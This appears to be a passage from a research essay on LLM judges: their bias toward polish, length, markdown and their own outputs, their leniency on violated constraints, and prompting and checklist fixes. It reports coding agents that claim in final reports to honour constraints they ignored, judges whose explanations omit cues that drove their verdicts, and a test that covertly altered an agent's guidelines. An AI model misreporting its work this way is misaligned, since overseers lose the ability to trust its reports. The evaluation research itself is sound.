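| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures don't show how much weight the judge gives each criterion, because they are correlations across whole systems, and a system that writes well often does other things well too. The judge also gave all its verdicts in the same output, so it may have decided which response it preferred and then marked that response as better in style.

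A second experiment is more informative because it changed one quality at a time. Feuer and colleagues altered every response from their top-scoring system, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters that had ranked above GPT-4, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the altered versions. When they changed one important fact in each response, the system's score fell by 13%. It fell by 63% when another model compressed the responses, with instructions not to remove any factual claims, and by 96% when the rewriting made them sarcastic. An obnoxious tone therefore cost about seven times as much as a factual error. (Part of the difference may be that GPT-4o-mini didn't notice some of the errors.)

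Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, fitted something close to the weighted sum above, with 87 qualities instead of two. They had 21 judges choose the better response in 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, each judge also decided which response had more of each quality, such as clarity, warmth or factual accuracy. Cao and colleagues then estimated the weights that best predicted judge $j$'s overall choices:

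$$P(j \text{ prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_j + \sum_k w_{jk} d_{jk})}}$$

Here $d_{jk}$ is 1 if judge $j$ rates response A as having more of quality $k$, −1 if it rates B as having more, and 0 if it rates them equal or its verdict changes when the order is swapped. The first column of figures below gives the average size of the weights, scaled so that the mean over all 87 qualities is 1. The second gives the share of pairs in which judges gave a consistent verdict on that quality.

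| Quality | Size of weight | Pairs with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 | 35% |
| Constraint satisfaction | 2.49 | 16% |
| Instruction adherence | 2.28 | 50% |
| Warmth | 1.41 | 34% |
| Conciseness | 1.29 | 60% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 65% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 38% |

Correctness and following the instruction count much more in the judges' choices than formatting or length, according to the regression weights, so judges don't simply put style first. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because qualities such as verbosity, elaboration and level of detail overlap, and the regression splits the weight among them.

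The second column helps explain how polish can outweigh following the instruction. A quality affects the verdict only if the judge sees a difference in it, and the judges consistently saw a difference in constraint satisfaction in only 16% of pairs, compared with 65% for verbosity. The low figure is partly justified, because many of the inputs probably contained no explicit constraints. But a broken constraint is also often harder to see than a difference in length, and judges disagree more about constraints even when they do see a difference. Among pairs of judges that preferred different responses overall, 93% of their verdicts on verbosity matched, but only 71% of those on constraint satisfaction did.

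Weights also differ between judges. When Cao and colleagues applied the majority's reading of each quality to every judge, instruction adherence had the largest positive weight for Gemma 4 31B. Formatting had the largest for Mistral Small 24B, followed by empathy.

### The same content in different packaging

The effect of polish is easiest to isolate when the content stays the same. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two versions of the answer to each of 50 questions, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. Another 50 pairs tested length by matching short answers, averaging 64 words, with padded versions averaging 178 words that were meant to add no new facts.

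On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people also chose the version they would rather read. The last two columns of the table give net preferences on all 50 pairs of each kind, from 1 (the judge always chose markdown or the longer answer) to −1 (it always chose the other version).

| Judge | Chose markdown (30 pairs) | Net preference for markdown | Net preference for longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
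| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| People | 57% | | |

Four of the five judges chose markdown much more often than people did. The human figure is shaky, since Soumik was one of the two annotators and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points, but that is far too small to explain the gap for either Gemini model.

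The preference for length varies more between judges. Llama and the Gemini models preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer. None of them judged by length alone. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 research ideas from machine learning conference papers, each in 15 versions. Some versions change only the style, for instance by adding grand claims about the future or sounding more confident. Others damage the idea by removing supporting detail or introducing a logical flaw, and some combine a damaged idea with impressive language. People checked a sample of 320 rewritten ideas and found that 93% kept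 the original substance.

Rewriting an idea in a different style changed the scores that four general-purpose judges gave it by an average of 0.57 points. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.19 points, which is reasonable because style affects clarity. But feasibility scores also changed, by 0.70 points, even though describing an experiment more confidently doesn't make it easier to run.

Ji and colleagues also measured how often a judge scored a good idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language. The average was 55%, but the rate was 90% for Qwen3.5-4B, 57% for the larger Qwen3.5-27B and 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. The measure counts equal scores as failures, so some of the failures may be ties caused by coarse scoring. Llama also rarely gave the better idea a higher score in simpler comparisons, which suggests that many of its scores tied. The average therefore doesn't show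 that these judges preferred the weak idea in persuasive language nearly half the time.

The changes in score were large enough to affect which ideas a research team would choose. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, a change of style altered 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

### A judge's own writing

A judge may also favor text that it wrote. This is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may really be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares responses of about equal quality, defined as scores within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. GPT-5-chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the scores. Human annotators mostly agreed about which pairs were equal, but the definition still depends on two LLM judges that have their own biases.

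Yang and colleagues measured how often each of 20 models picked its own response in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked a given response by another model in comparisons that didn't involve its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 74% against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' responses, picking its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three showed almost no preference.

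Self-preference matters when the candidates come from different models, as in a system ranking. In ordinary best-of-n, one model writes all the candidates, so a fixed bonus for its responses cancels out, as input-level effects do. Self-preference can then change the choice only if some drafts are more familiar to the judge than others.

### Cues that judges don't mention

A judge's explanations often leave out what influenced its verdict, so reading them can miss bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older LLM judges compare answers to factual questions and pieces of creative writing. After each pair, they added a false label for each response, such as a claim that an expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950. They then swapped the labels and checked whether the verdict changed.

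On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950 than when the dates were reversed. Its explanations never mentioned the dates. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B's explanations included some cues more often. They mentioned the author's education in 76% of cases for factual answers, but in only 13% for creative writing, where swapping those labels shifted its choices by 74 points. Gender labels had little effect on any of the judges.

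These cues are labels attached to a response rather than polish in its text, but they are still a good reason not to trust an explanation that praises a response's accuracy without mentioning its bullet points. The shop would learn more by removing the formatting from both replies and running the judge again.

### People like polish too

A judge that stands in for people should share their preferences, and people often prefer clear formatting and a friendly tone. Zeng and colleagues say that both people and judges often lean toward a more engaging response. People therefore have their own value of $b$ in the weighted sum, and only the judge's excess over it is an error, rather than the judge's whole preference for polish, as assumed so far.

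By that standard, GPT-4o's preference for markdown in Soumik's test was not a mistake, but the other four judges chose markdown more often than people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. Some of that excess may be justified. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for factual and mathematical questions but had no net preference for either format in creative writing, which is sensible if headings and lists make technical answers easier to follow. The human study was too small to show whether people's preferences vary in the same way.

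A preference for length can raise or lower a judge's measured accuracy, depending on the labels. In Cao and colleagues' data, always choosing the more verbose response would match the label 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset labeled by an AI model, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. Choosing the response with the more correct final answer was more reliable, doing better than chance in all 17 of their datasets.

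This complicates validating a judge against general preference votes. If voters reward polish, a judge that also rewards polish agrees with them more often, and the agreement rate doesn't show how much of that agreement comes from a shared preference for bullet points. Some customers might also vote for reply B because it promises delivery on Thursday, but they would stop liking that promise if the order didn't arrive. The shop prohibited new delivery dates for a reason, and a judge that selects its replies should apply the shop's standard.

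### Instructions that reduce the effect

Researchers have tried several ways to make judges pay less attention to polish by changing the prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Judge | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules, such as putting the instruction first | GPT-4 | Accuracy on adversarial LLMBar pairs | 73.1% | 80.8% |
| The rules, plus criteria and a sample answer written by the judge | GPT-4 | Accuracy on adversarial LLMBar pairs | 73.1% | 82.8% |
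| Step-by-step analysis before the verdict | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Net preference for markdown | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Step-by-step analysis before the verdict | Claude Sonnet 4 | Net preference for markdown | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| A request to consider the influence of style | Average of four judges | Good plain idea scored above weak persuasive one | 55% | 57% |

The rules Zeng and colleagues wrote are the most efficient improvement, because they take only a few lines and need no extra calls. Having the judge first write its own criteria and answer added only two points on the adversarial pairs overall, but it raised accuracy on the pairs with neighboring instructions from 78.7% to 85.4%.

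The evidence on step-by-step analysis is mixed. When Zeng and colleagues added it to their rules, GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell from 80.8% to 76.6%, because its reasoning often favored the more polished response. In Soumik's tests two years later, a step-by-step prompt raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%, while the other four judges gained between zero and four points. Claude may have gained so much partly because it called fewer ties. On MT-Bench, the same prompt cut its ties from 24% to 4% of pairs. The prompt also moved GPT-4o's net preference for longer answers from −0.04 to 0.26. A prompt that reduces one surface preference can strengthen another, so it is worth testing for both.

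Warning the judges about style did little on average, but it had opposite effects on different judges. In Ji and colleagues' test, the warning raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of preferring the good plain idea from 57% to 77%, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 90% to 77%. A separate model trained to identify each idea's style and tell the judge what to ignore worked much better, raising the average for the four judges to 90%. Even then, the judges remained almost as sensitive to style, with a change of style moving their scores by 0.50 points instead of 0.57.

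To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge compare two responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response that won on most of these was the winner. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% compared with scoring each response on its own, among models that had shown strong self-preference.

Cao and colleagues also kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities but replaced the judge's own weighting with weights calculated from labeled examples in each dataset. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Because the verdicts stayed the same, the whole gain came from combining them differently. Part of it came from RM-Bench, a dataset whose pairs set style against quality so consistently that the weights are easy to learn. Without that dataset, the average gain was 4.0 points.

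Using 87 qualities takes 174 calls per pair, but six well-chosen ones came within 1.4 points of the full set for each of the four judges tested. Listing those six in the judge's prompt and letting the judge weigh them raised agreement by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Calculating the weights instead was clearly better for three of the judges and made almost no difference for the fourth.

In the parcel example, reply A comes first if the weight on following the instruction rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and the weight on polish falls to 0.25. But no choice of weights helps if the judge doesn't detect that reply B promises delivery on Thursday.

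## How judges miss broken constraints

Judging each constraint separately should help, because the judge has to answer a question about the delivery date alone, and reply B's warmth shouldn't matter. The judge can still answer incorrectly, most often by marking a constraint as met when it isn't.

This mistake barely lowers the usual accuracy figure. A judge that always answers "yes" is right in seven of its eight verdicts on the online shop's two replies, an accuracy of 87.5%. But it gives both replies a perfect score, so the shop has to choose between them at random.

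### The judge that always says yes

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) collected 141 instructions containing 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, responded to each instruction, and people labeled whether the response met each constraint, giving 555 a "yes", 33 a "partial" and 65 a "no". A judge that always answers "yes" would have an accuracy of 555/653, or 0.850.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges, four of them both with and without reasoning, for eleven configurations in total. Only three configurations were more accurate than the always-yes judge. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about five more of the 653 constraints correctly than the always-yes judge did.

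Macro-F1 is more informative here because it averages the F1 scores for the three labels, giving the much rarer "no" and "partial" as much weight as "yes". The judge that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.92 for "yes" and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.31.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 0.518 |
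| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 0.529 |
| Always "yes" | | 0.850 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None available | 0.770 | 0.441 |

All the real judges have a higher macro-F1 than the always-yes judge, so they catch some violations. But a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the always-yes judge over Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the best macro-F1.

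To see why, suppose responses violate a share $v$ of their constraints. The judge accepts a constraint that the response meets with probability $s$ and catches a violation with probability $h$. Its accuracy is

$$(1-v)\,s + v\,h$$

With $v$ at 0.15, a judge that catches two thirds of the violations and wrongly rejects 12% of the met constraints is about 85% accurate, the same as a judge that always says yes and catches none. The problem gets worse as the models being judged improve, because they violate fewer constraints. If $v$ is 0.05, the always-yes judge is 95% accurate.

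Balanced accuracy, $(s+h)/2$, gives equal weight to both abilities. It also has a direct meaning for within-input selection. Suppose two responses differ on one constraint, which one of them meets and the other violates. The judge picks the right response if it gets both verdicts right, and it has to toss a coin if it gives both responses the same verdict. If its mistakes on the two responses are independent, its chance of choosing correctly is

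$$sh + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(1-h) + (1-s)h\right] = \frac{s+h}{2}$$

For the judge that catches two thirds of the violations, this is about 77%. For the always-yes judge it is 50%.

Researchers still validate judges of constraints with a single agreement figure. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge eight constraints, such as keeping a given tone and avoiding contradictions. On 250 responses, the judge's agreement with two annotators was 0.82 and 0.83, which the paper describes as highly reliable. Yet in the main results, the judge found an average compliance rate of 94% across the eight constraints and seven models. If the agreement figures are plain percentages and the 250 responses resemble the rest, the judge reported violations in about 6% of cases but disagreed with each annotator in 17% or 18%. Even if every violation it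 reported was real, it caught about 6 violations per 100 cases and missed 17 or 18, which is about three quarters of the total.

### Partial compliance

One of MCJudgeBench's instructions asks for two grammatical sentences that don't use the letter "e". The response's first sentence avoids the letter, but its second is "A fox hops near a lone tree." The annotators marked "yes" for writing two sentences and for grammar, and "no" for avoiding the letter. A judge that always answers "yes" would be right on two of the three. The violation is obvious when searching for the letter but easy to miss when reading for meaning. Language models have the added difficulty of processing tokens instead of letters.

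Judges handled the "partial" label worst. Annotators used it when a response clearly met part of a constraint but not all of it. Lee and colleagues found that most judges marked these cases "yes" more often than "partial". Partial cases make up a third of the 98 constraints that responses did not fully meet, so this error alone could hide many failures.

Accepting near misses is particularly damaging in best-of-n selection, where decent drafts probably differ more often by near misses than by complete failures. If an instruction asks for three examples and one draft gives three while another gives two, a judge that accepts both can't choose between them.

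Judges are similarly generous to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just writing text. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists partial completion and overlooked details, such as "nearest" or "cheapest", among the reasons judges wrongly accept an agent's work on a phone. In about a fifth of the disagreements between the judge and people in *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, the agent acknowledged a constraint in its final report but didn't act on it. The human evaluators consistently failed these agents, while the judge was more lenient.

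Sometimes developers make the scoring lenient themselves. Purpura and colleagues had their judge score compliance from 1 to 10, then counted any score of 5 or higher as full compliance.

### Constraints that judges dispute

Many of MCJudgeBench's constraints are easy to check. *RubricEval* concentrates on cases where judges disagree. It started with 20,685 constraints from existing benchmarks and a response to each instruction. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) checked each response against all its constraints at once, and *RubricEval* dropped every constraint on which all four agreed. The same judges then checked the remaining constraints one at a time. If they now agreed, the constraint went into an easy set of 2,034. If not, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four explanations and gave their own verdicts. When those two agreed, the constraint went into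 a hard set of 1,452, with their verdict as the reference label.

GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.41% on the easy set but only 55.97% on the hard one. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65%, GPT-5.1 72.28% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.04%. By the formula above, when two responses differ on one such constraint, GPT-4o would choose correctly about 56% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 83%.

The hard set contains only 7% of the original constraints, so these scores don't measure how often the judges fail in ordinary use. The scores are also less fair to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than to GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the hard set, so the set excludes every constraint that all four judged correctly. That exclusion would lower its score even if it were a good judge. GPT-4o was not one of the four, so its low score is better evidence of a real weakness.

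o3 has the highest score on the hard set, 84.81%, but it helped to set the labels. People who checked 160 labels from both sets agreed with only 85% of them. Gemini 3 Pro is therefore close to the highest score that this test can meaningfully measure, and its 27-point lead over GPT-4o is strong evidence that a better model misses far fewer of these violations.

### Showing the judge less

A judge may also miss a violation because it doesn't find the relevant passage. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) gave models an outline and asked them to write a document in which each section had its own constraints. One section might have to describe the origins of an ice hockey tournament, and another might need a table. People then checked 305 cases and decided that the text met the constraint in 227 and not in the other 78.

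Two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-4-31B, assessed the same 305 cases. In one test, each judge saw the full request, the whole document and the one constraint in question. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 279 cases and Gemma-4-31B accepted 292. In another test, each judge saw only the passage, table, list or piece of code that the constraint applied to, with a short request for that section.

| Judge | Text shown | Compliant cases accepted (of 227) | Violations caught (of 78) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
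|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 205 | 4 | 69% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant part | 131 | 49 | 59% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 224 | 10 | 77% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant part | 221 | 33 | 83% | 70% |

With the whole document, Qwen2.5-32B caught 4 of the 78 violations and did no better than chance by balanced accuracy. With only the relevant part, it caught 49, but it also rejected 96 compliant cases, so its accuracy fell. Gemma-4-31B caught more than three times as many violations with only the relevant part as with the whole document, and it wrongly rejected only three more compliant cases, but it still missed 45 violations.

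Goldstein and colleagues conclude that a judge with a long document mostly has trouble finding the right passage, not judging it. That is plausible, but the two tests differed in more than the length of the text. The full request also contained all the other constraints, which may have distracted the judges. The human annotators saw only the relevant part, which favors judges that saw the same thing. If a document described the tournament's origins in the wrong section, a judge with the whole document might understandably accept it. The researchers also chose the cases partly by how Qwen2.5-32B had judged the relevant parts, so that model's error rates may differ on an ordinary sample.

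Still, the effect is large, and it doesn't seem to require very precise excerpts. Showing the judge the whole section around a table or list, instead of just the table or list, changed macro-F1 by at most one point.

Something similar happened in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle phone calls. A judge that assessed general statements about each call agreed with a checking program on 76 of 88 calls. When the researchers asked it explicit questions and gave it the matching evidence for each, agreement rose to 85. (The program is not a perfect standard, since it misread some spoken postal codes.)

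The shop gains nothing by cutting text from a 30-word reply, but it could leave out a long earlier conversation when the judge only needs to check whether the reply promises a date.

### When violations are easy to find

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a test of four judges on 500 task-constraint pairs. For each pair, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote one answer meant to meet the constraint and one meant to violate it. The judges correctly identified 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but only 84.9% to 91.1% of the compliant answers.

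The way the models produced the answers could explain this result. A model told to break a rule will usually break it completely. If the rule is to write without pronouns, its answer will be full of them. A model that tries to follow the rule and fails might use a single pronoun in the third paragraph, which is much harder to spot.

The labels for the compliant answers are also less certain. Canaverde and colleagues treated each answer as compliant or not according to what they had asked for, and checked only a subset by hand. Breaking a constraint on purpose is easy, particularly since they had removed constraints that models tend to meet without being asked. Meeting one can be difficult. If GPT-5.2 tried to meet a constraint and failed, a judge that noticed the failure would lose a point for it. Some of the 9% to 15% of "mistakes" on compliant answers may therefore be correct verdicts.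 (They had also removed constraints on which judges often disagreed, which made the test easier in both directions.)

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a second study with deliberate violations, helps to separate these explanations. The researchers simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, insurers and healthcare providers. They secretly altered some of the agent's guidelines so that it would break the real ones, and kept an alteration only if a judge missed the resulting violation.

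| Judge | Compliant turns judged correctly | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% to 93% | 78% to 84% |
| GPT-4o | 83% to 90% | 51% to 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% to 57% | 15% to 27% |

Each range covers the three industries. The figures for compliant turns understate how readily the judges accepted them, because a judge also had to name the guideline that applied. All three judges were worse at catching violations than at accepting compliant turns, although the violations were as deliberate as SEQUOR's. Detection therefore seems to depend on how obvious a violation is, not on whether someone planned it. But Yang and colleagues chose violations that a judge had missed, so they were bound to find low detection rates, just as Canaverde and colleagues were likely to find high ones.

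Most judges are too lenient with violations that arise naturally, which are the best guide to what a judge will meet in practice. This was true of judges on MCJudgeBench's partial cases and of both of LIFT's judges when they saw whole documents. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessing feedback on high school students' incorrect programs recognized more than 96% of the valid outputs but less than 25% of the invalid ones. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses.

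There are exceptions. ChatGPT did the reverse in *UDHRBench*, and Qwen2.5-32B rejected 42% of LIFT's compliant cases once it saw only the relevant part. Nobody has yet tested the same judges on natural and deliberate violations of the same constraints. Such a test would show how much of SEQUOR's result comes from the way its answers were written. For now, the most likely explanation is that its violations are obvious, and a 98% detection rate on such violations is no reason to expect a judge to notice reply B's promise of Thursday.

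### The hardest constraints

How hard a constraint is to check depends on the judge. On *RubricEval*, GPT-4o correctly judged only 61.3% of constraints on the order of items in a response, while gpt-oss-120b correctly judged 94.7%. GPT-4o was generally weak at judging constraints on form, including formats and numerical limits.

The other three judges in this comparison had more trouble with constraints that lack a clear standard. Each was less accurate than it was overall at judging whether a response stayed on topic, met a quality requirement, or kept to a persona such as a painfully shy 11-year-old. People may disagree about these constraints, so some of the judges' mistakes may be differences of opinion.

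A program can check many constraints on form more reliably than a judge can. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes short programs to check requirements such as a keyword or a fixed structure, while an LLM judge checks requirements such as a positive tone. If a program keeps failing to run, the judge checks that constraint instead. The shop could do the same by counting the words in each reply with a program and asking a judge about the apology and the delivery date.

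Programs check constraints literally, though, so their results can be misleading. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) used a program to check whether responses avoided a forbidden letter. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of those cases it had declined the task as infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. The program was right that the letter appeared, but its total greatly overstates how often the model attempted the task and carelessly used the letter.

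### Reasoning and separate questions

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before each verdict can help with constraints that a program can't check, and so can asking it about each constraint in a separate call. *RubricEval* tested both changes, and the table shows GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy.

| Prompt | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, no explanation | 69.1% | 50.5% |
| Whole list, with explanation | 79.8% | 59.0% |
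| One constraint per call, no explanation | 86.5% | 56.0% |
| One constraint per call, with explanation | 95.7% | 63.2% |

Separate calls and explanations each helped on both sets, and they worked best together. Separate calls made the larger difference on the easy set and explanations on the hard set, so a developer who can make only one change might do better with explanations if the constraints are difficult. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern.

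The benefit of separate calls is probably smaller than in the table. RubricEval kept only constraints on which four judges had disagreed when they saw the whole list, so it left out the cases that judges handled well in that format. The easy set consists of constraints on which the same judges then agreed in separate calls with explanations. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so its 95.7% mostly reflects agreement with itself. Qwen2.5-32B was not one of them, and with explanations it gained 10.8 points from separate calls on the easy set and 5.2 on the hard one.

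Both changes also made the judges' scores more alike. On another benchmark, three judges scored the same model's responses. When they saw the whole list and gave no explanations, the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate calls and explanations, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

Lee and colleagues' choice of cases affects their evidence on reasoning less. Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for each of the four models they tested with and without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it also lowered accuracy from 0.855 to 0.836, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have turned reasoning off.

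However, reasoning can make a judge less consistent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same constraints five times, its answer changed at least once on 2.9% of them without reasoning and on 14.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning slightly reduced this rate, from 5.7% to 5.2%. A judge like Haiku with reasoning could accept reply B's delivery date on one run and reject it on the next, so it may help to ask about the date several times and take the majority verdict.

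## From checking constraints to ranking responses

In constraint-by-constraint judging, the judge gives a verdict on each constraint, and a program adds up the verdicts and keeps the response with the highest total. A wrong verdict does harm only if it changes which response has the highest total, so you can't tell how often the program will keep the better response from the judge's accuracy on single constraints alone.

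Suppose replies A and B differ on one constraint, which A meets and B violates. If the judge's mistakes on the two replies are independent, its chance of choosing correctly is its balanced accuracy, as shown earlier. That figure includes both cases where the judge scores A higher and cases where it scores the replies equally and picks A at random. The table separates the two. $h$ is still the probability that the judge catches a violation, and $f$ ($1-s$ in the earlier notation) is the probability of a false alarm, where it rejects a constraint that the reply meets.

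| Outcome | Verdicts | Probability | With $h$ = 0.5 and $f$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | Accepts A, rejects B | $h(1-f)$ | 45% |
| B wins | Rejects A, accepts B | $f(1-h)$ | 5% |
| Tie | Same verdict on both | the rest | 50% |

If the shop breaks ties with a coin toss, it sends the right reply 70% of the time. Five sixths of the wrong choices come from ties, and the other sixth from the judge scoring B higher. If replies meet 85% of their constraints overall, the same judge's accuracy on single constraints is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 84%.

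### False alarms on the other constraints

The 70% is too optimistic, because A and B also share three constraints that both of them meet. If the judge wrongly rejects A's apology, A loses a point and may fall level with B or behind it. Each shared constraint gives A a one-point advantage with probability $f(1-f)$, which is 9% here, and a one-point disadvantage with the same probability. If $N$ is the net effect of all the shared constraints, the chance of a correct choice is

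$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{h-f}{2}\,\big[P(N=0)+P(N=1)\big]$$

The chance falls from 70% to 65.5% with three shared constraints and to 61% with nine, even if the judge's accuracy on single constraints stays at 84%.

Constraints that both replies violate reduce accuracy more than constraints that both meet. This judge catches only half of all violations, so half the time it catches the violation in just one of the replies and favors the other. A single shared violation lowers the chance of a correct choice from 70% to 65%, about as much as three constraints that both replies meet.

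Real judges may do better than this because their mistakes are not fully independent. If a judge misreads a constraint the same way for both replies, it takes a point from each, and their order stays the same.

### IF-RewardBench

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to measure how well judges check constraints and how well the resulting totals rank the responses. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 continue a longer conversation, and 247 involve a system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a developer gives a chatbot before any user writes to it.

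Sixteen models wrote the responses, but all eight responses to any one instruction came from the same model, as in ordinary best-of-n. This limits differences in style. Wen and colleagues dropped responses that belonged to no usable pair, which left 6,011. They checked constraints with a program where one existed. For the other constraints, two annotators judged each response, and a third person resolved their disagreements. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints.

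Counting violated constraints is a poor way to decide which response is better. If one reply gives a forbidden delivery date and another omits a required apology, each has one violation, and which is worse is a matter of opinion. Wen and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if one response did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Two annotators then reviewed each pair and removed it if, for example, the responses differed greatly in writing quality, or if both violated a constraint but the losing response violated it less severely. This left 9,145 pairs, about 71% of those reviewed. The better response was the longer one in 49% of them, so a judge can't do better than chance by always choosing the longer response.

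The remaining pairs have unusually reliable labels, but they exclude the trade-offs that a shop may have to make between one violation and another.

The table gives results for people who had not worked on the labels and for nine of the 14 general-purpose models. The F1 columns show how well each judge identified met and violated constraints. The last two columns give Kendall's tau-b between the judge's ranking and the labels, averaged over instructions. Wen and colleagues did not test every judge on both constraint checking and ranking.

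| Judge | F1, met | F1, violated | Tau, constraint by constraint | Tau, overall judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
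| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 |

F1 for met constraints hardly varies between judges. People and Llama 3.3 70B differ by only 0.078, and a judge that accepted everything would score about 0.85. The gap between people and Llama is 0.409 on violated constraints and 0.517 on ranking. Someone who validated these judges mainly on met constraints would think they were nearly interchangeable.

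One can estimate $h$ and $f$ from the two F1 scores and the share of met constraints by treating the averages as though they came from a single pool of verdicts. By this rough calculation, people caught 68% of the violations, Gemini 3 Pro caught 60% and Llama 3.3 70B caught 25%. Their false alarm rates were much closer together, at 5%, 5% and 8%. Llama's estimated accuracy on single constraints is about 75%, the same as a judge would get by marking every constraint as met. When two responses differ on one constraint and share no others, Llama would choose correctly about 58% of the time.

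People reached a tau of only 0.755, which means they ordered at most about 88% of the pairs correctly. So some of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and a perfect score probably comes from constraints that careful people disagree about. Stronger models have come out since Wen and colleagues ran these tests, and the best judges may now be closer to the human figure.

### With and without a checklist

For overall judging, Wen and colleagues gave the judge an instruction and two responses, without a list of constraints, and asked it to choose the better response, giving priority to instruction following. They repeated this for every pair of responses to an instruction and used the results to rank the responses with Elo, a rating method from chess.

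Every judge in the table that was tested both with and without the checklist ranked responses better with it. The advantage was modest for Gemini 3 Flash (a tau of 0.572 with the checklist against 0.513 without) and large for Llama 3.3 70B (0.238 against 0.054). A tau of 0.054 means that Llama ordered about 53% of the pairs correctly without the checklist, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

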